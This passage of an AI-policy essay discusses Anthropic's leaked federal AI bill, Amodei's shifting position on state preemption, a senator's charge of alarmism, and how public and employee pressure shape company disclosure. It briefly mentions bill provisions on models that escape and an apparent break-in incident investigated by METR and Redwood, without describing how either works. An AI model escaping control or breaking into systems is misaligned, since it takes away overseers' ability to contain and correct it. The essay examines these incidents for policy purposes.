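Anthropic had a reason to want limits on the government's power, since the government had forced it to withdraw two models a few months earlier. A spokesperson said the bill contained sensible policies that the company had promoted openly since June. Hashim also praised the bill's provisions on security, on models that escape and on automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

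By the end of November, Amodei's public position was closer to the critics'. He wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that it should not weaken companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The backlash probably contributed to the change. However, Amodei's essay sets out principles, and Anthropic's next draft will be better evidence of what the company wants.

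### Does alarm serve the companies?

In a letter to Amodei on 5 October, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, accused him of an "alarmist approach" to AI. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and Moreno asked how it could invite Americans to invest while warning them that its product could lead to their extinction, according to *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026). He wanted Amodei to talk more about how AI could strengthen national security.

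Moreno thinks the warnings should put investors off, but other critics think they are good for business. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of using frightening scenarios as marketing, or of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has supported regulation even when people accused it of hype or of trying to capture regulators. He also says it has often given up revenue or much of its lead to do what it thought was right. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because they don't know what the company would have earned otherwise. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of its 14-day wait. Investors apparently did not expect a wait of that length to cost the company much, although one morning's trading is weak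 evidence.

The leaked bill is more revealing than the speeches because Anthropic did not write it for the public. It is evidence against the idea that the company wants harsh rules to shut out competitors, since unlicensed evaluators and a high bar for blocking models would exclude very few of them. But it supports the simpler suspicion that Anthropic's business interests influence the laws it asks for. Amodei's warnings can still be sincere, and they are no less likely to be true because his company might profit from them.

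### How inside and outside pressure affect each other

Employees can give outside campaigners credibility and facts. In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, published in September, Carson (2026) used Coxon's resignation and the chief executives' statements to press Congress for new laws. Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked for mandatory reporting of serious incidents during internal tests, guaranteed access for auditors, and binding standards for high-risk internal evaluations. He could be this specific because OpenAI and the METR and Redwood investigators had published details of the break-in.

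Outside pressure can also make it harder for a company to ignore its own staff. In September 1981, police arrested about 1,900 people blockading the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. That same month, an engineer at the company that owned it discovered that colleagues had used the wrong diagrams when designing some of the plant's earthquake supports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspended the plant's licence that November. The protesters had not found the error, and the NRC might have acted without them, but so much public attention would have made the engineer's discovery very hard to ignore. The plant still opened a few years later, after expensive repairs.

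A company's reputation can also give safety-minded recruits some leverage. Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this effect but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages its competitors to race too.

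Public hostility can make companies more secretive. OpenAI gave its critics a lot of material when it let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face break-in. A company that kept a similar incident secret would have avoided that criticism, and other executives may conclude that disclosure is unwise. Managers who feel under attack may also treat an employee who agrees with the protesters as disloyal, even if the employee has a good technical argument.

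Legislators can reduce this problem by punishing concealment much more severely than an honest report, as the FAA does when it waives penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes. INPO went further and kept its findings confidential. AI companies could instead give a regulator full details of an incident and publish a summary that leaves out anything useful to attackers or competitors. Campaigners could encourage this by criticizing most harshly the companies that disclose the least.
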